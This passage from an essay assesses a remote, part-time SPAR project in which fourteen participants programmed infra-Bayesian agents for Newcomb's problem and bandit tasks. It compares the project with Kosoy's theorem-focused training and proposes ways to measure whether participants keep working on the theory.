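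A programming project is also easier to divide. One person can write the code for Newcomb's problem while another tests the bandits, and fourteen people working 5 to 20 hours a week contribute 900 to 3,600 hours in total. Beginners can't divide a proof this way until somebody knows its main steps. Programmers also get feedback sooner. A programmer whose agent disagrees with the Bayesian one knows within minutes that something is wrong, whereas a student may spend a month on a lemma before discovering that it is false.

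Partial success is also worth more in programming than in proving theorems. If the team had failed on Newcomb's problem, it could still have published the bandit results, whereas someone who proves most of a theorem may have nothing to publish. Kosoy partly avoided this problem by having trainees write up existing ideas, which is a sensible project for a few months if the trainee already knows enough mathematics.

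SPAR was also much easier to organise than the programme Kosoy had to cancel, which needed money for stipends, travel and a two-week workshop. SPAR is remote and part-time, so people can take part alongside a job or a degree. It handles the administration, offers up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing, and asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. Over three months, that is about 2 to 9 hours for each of Rapoport's participants. SPAR accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS scholar, so people who had been through Kosoy's track could lead projects without taking up her time.

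Even with these advantages, theorists would still have to prove which extensions of the program keep its worst-case guarantee. The most useful outcome of another such project might be a precise question, raised by the programming, that a theorist could answer.

### How to tell whether participants stay

The team wrote that some follow-up work was already under way and that decisions over several steps were a priority. SPAR says that many mentors and participants keep working together after the three months, but gives no figure. So a few of the fourteen are probably still involved. Less than seven months have passed since the programme ended, and a second paper could easily take longer.

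In May 2027, a year after the programme's end, SPAR or Rapoport could ask all fourteen participants how many hours they had spent on infra-Bayesianism in the previous month and, if none, what they were doing instead. Published work would be a useful check on their answers, since people tend to give encouraging answers to a former mentor. A second paper by several of the same people would be good evidence, and one without Rapoport would be better, because it would show that they could choose their own problem.

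It would also help to know what happened to applicants whom Rapoport seriously considered but didn't take. If they were as likely as those who took part to be working on the theory a year later, the project may only have attracted people who were already interested. The numbers would be too small for firm conclusions. Even if none of the fourteen stayed, the long-run share of people who stay after projects like this could still be almost one in five. But if just two of the fourteen found research positions in infra-Bayesianism, the number of people with such positions would rise from three to five.
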